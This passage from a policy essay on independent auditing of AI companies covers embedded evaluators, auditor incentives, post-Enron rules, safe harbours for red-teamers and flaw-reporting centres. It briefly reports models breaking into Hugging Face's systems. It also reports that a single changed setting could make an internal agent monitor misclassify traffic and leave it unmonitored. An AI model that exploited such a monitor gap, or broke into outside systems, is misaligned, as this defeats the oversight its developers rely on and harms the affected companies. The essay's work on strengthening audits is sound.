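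This is much better than a bare promise of access. But Charnock and colleagues also mention an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before the findings came out. A company that used it would look as though it had something to hide, but the public would never learn what it was. A good contract would therefore leave the clause out.

Their best evidence that evaluators should work on site comes from a trial in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic. That traffic was then much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. A similar flaw could let some of a chatbot's conversations bypass its filters, and a tester sending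 questions from outside might never find it.

A second visit went less well. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer, investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, access does not guarantee useful results.

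Charnock and colleagues make detailed recommendations only for auditing a company's own use of AI: how it monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Auditors following this plan could work at Northmere for a year without testing the filter on biology questions. To cover dangerous answers, the contract would also have to include the safeguards on public products.

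A company can also end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei (2026) has since gone some way towards answering this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

### When the company picks and pays the auditor

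Suppose Northmere pays its auditor $1 million a year and normally renews the contract nine times out of ten. The auditor can expect nine more audits on average:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

Suppose a critical report would halve the chance of the next renewal, from 90% to 45%. If the auditor keeps the contract anyway, the chance of each later renewal returns to 90%, so the expected number of further audits falls to 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. An honest report would therefore cost the auditor about $4.5 million in expected fees, even if nobody at Northmere made a threat. A rule that the fee may not depend on the result, like the one in Illinois, would not help much, because it covers this year's fee and not next year's contract.

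An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, suggests that changing this arrangement makes audits more accurate. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants. In a randomly chosen group, they had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. It is also easier to recheck a chimney's emissions than a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks.

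The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund AI evaluators and keep them independent. It says safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. This is accurate for most tests that require inside access, but "entirely" is slightly too strong because GAO picked its own targets and needed nobody's permission. If the clearinghouse also assigned auditors at random, Northmere could not punish a critical auditor by hiring another.

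Social ties, as well as payment, can compromise an auditor's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but they still exist. SE Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

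The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also says that the rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. Under such rules, Northmere's auditor could finish the audit while considering a job offer from Northmere.

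The fear of losing access affects nonprofits that charge nothing as well as firms that depend on fees, but it matters less to an organisation with other work to do. In a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, somebody from Redwood Research wrote that losing the organisation's official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". That is a good position for an auditor, although an organisation that has less contact with the companies may also know less about them.

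### What accountants changed after Enron

The arrangement between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had much in common with what Chiodo and Edwards fear. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. The year before, Andersen had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Andersen staff had offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen auditor.

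Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The table sets its main rules for auditors beside the nearest AI proposals.

| Rule for financial auditors | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Independent directors, not executives, hire and oversee the auditor | Under the White House accord, independent directors receive the auditor's report |
| The auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting | Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other |
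| The partners in charge of the audit must rotate off after five years | Charnock and colleagues' continuous assessments would make such a rule more necessary |
| An auditor's staff must wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client, or the firm loses the audit | Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods, mainly to keep secrets from competitors |
| A public board inspects the audit firms | Brundage and colleagues want a body to audit the auditors, and California will keep a register |

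The ban on consulting would be awkward for one of Anthropic's choices. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and it has appointed the consulting firm Accenture as one of them. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell Claude to businesses, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it does have a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. (By coincidence, Accenture used to be Arthur Andersen's consulting arm.)

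Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. In 2023 the public board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined. They deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, two decades of rules had not made auditing reliably good, even though accountants have agreed standards to work from. AI auditors would need inspections at least as much. An inspector could rerun part of an audit on the same version of the chatbot and see whether the results matched.

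### Independent audits of the wrong thing

An independent auditor can still check something that hardly matters. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. It first warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

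CDT gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. The law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit.

The current plans for chatbots have all three faults CDT warned about. Embedded evaluators who look only at a company's internal agents would miss dangerous answers to customers. The Illinois audit doesn't cover help with ordinary bombs, a more likely threat to most people than an engineered virus. California's law lets a company use an audit as evidence in court without publishing it, which may help the company more than anyone else.

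Legislators could fix all of these problems by changing what the auditor must examine and who may read the result, but writing good tests is harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, because evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended and nobody can fully predict how people will use a system.

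### Researchers whom no company hired

Fire and colleagues tested the Reddit jailbreak without being invited by any of the companies. Outsiders like them have no contract to lose and can choose targets that a company would rather avoid. But they work without permission, and a company's terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. A researcher who tests a chatbot with dangerous questions looks much like an attacker, so the company may close the account.

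The risk of being banned discourages people from testing these systems, because an academic might lose the tool on which a whole project depends. When the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills, the company banned him. His work concerned copyright, and a company could much more easily justify banning someone who was testing answers about poisons.

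Lawsuits seem to be rarer, though the threat of one can be enough to deter research. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group published research on hate speech on the platform, and a federal judge dismissed the case the following year. American researchers also worry about laws against unauthorised computer access and breaking digital locks. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption from the digital-locks law for AI safety research, partly because it thought researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms.

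*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, proposes as a remedy that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

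An attacker could falsely claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside organisations, such as universities, could vet people in advance, and that companies could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend. Vetting would not catch every attacker, so it would be safer to protect the testing of safeguards but require researchers to report dangerous answers quickly and keep them confidential. Hurel and colleagues list similar terms for contracted evaluators, who would have to report dangerous dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours. The terms would also protect good-faith researchers from liability.

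A safe harbour would not ensure that the right people hear about a flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on six chatbots currently has to contact six companies, some of which have no channel for such reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. Software security has had a similar centre since 1988, when the US government funded one at Carnegie Mellon University after a worm disabled thousands of computers.

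The centre could also record when each company fixed the flaw. Journalists and auditors would then have learned, without testing it themselves, that the Reddit jailbreak still worked after seven months. Software researchers often give companies 90 days before they publish a flaw, but that would be too long for a jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste. It might be wise never to publish the jailbreak itself, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves, so the centre would need much the same protection as the companies' own records.

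### How many people could do this work

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people or organisations qualified to audit safeguards on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues say only that relatively few organisations can carry out embedded assessments.

AI assurance is a broad term for checking that AI systems work as claimed. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the UK sold it and that 84 of them specialised in it. Most of that work has little to do with jailbreaks or biological weapons. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reports the argument that making it a profession could help.

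Auditing the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied would take 72 people if each company had a team the size of METR's at Anthropic. The number could be higher if, as Chiodo argues, an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. An audit of dangerous answers would also need virologists, chemists and explosives experts. AI companies compete for many of the same people.

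The rules that keep auditors independent make the shortage of auditors worse. Former employees of a company know its safeguards best, but a waiting period would keep them from auditing it. Rotation requires other qualified auditors to take over, and random assignment works badly when only two organisations have the right skills. Legislators could start with short waiting periods and lengthen them as more people enter the field. Government specialists could also answer narrow questions for several audit teams, such as whether a chatbot's answer about a nerve agent is correct, so that each team would not need its own chemist.
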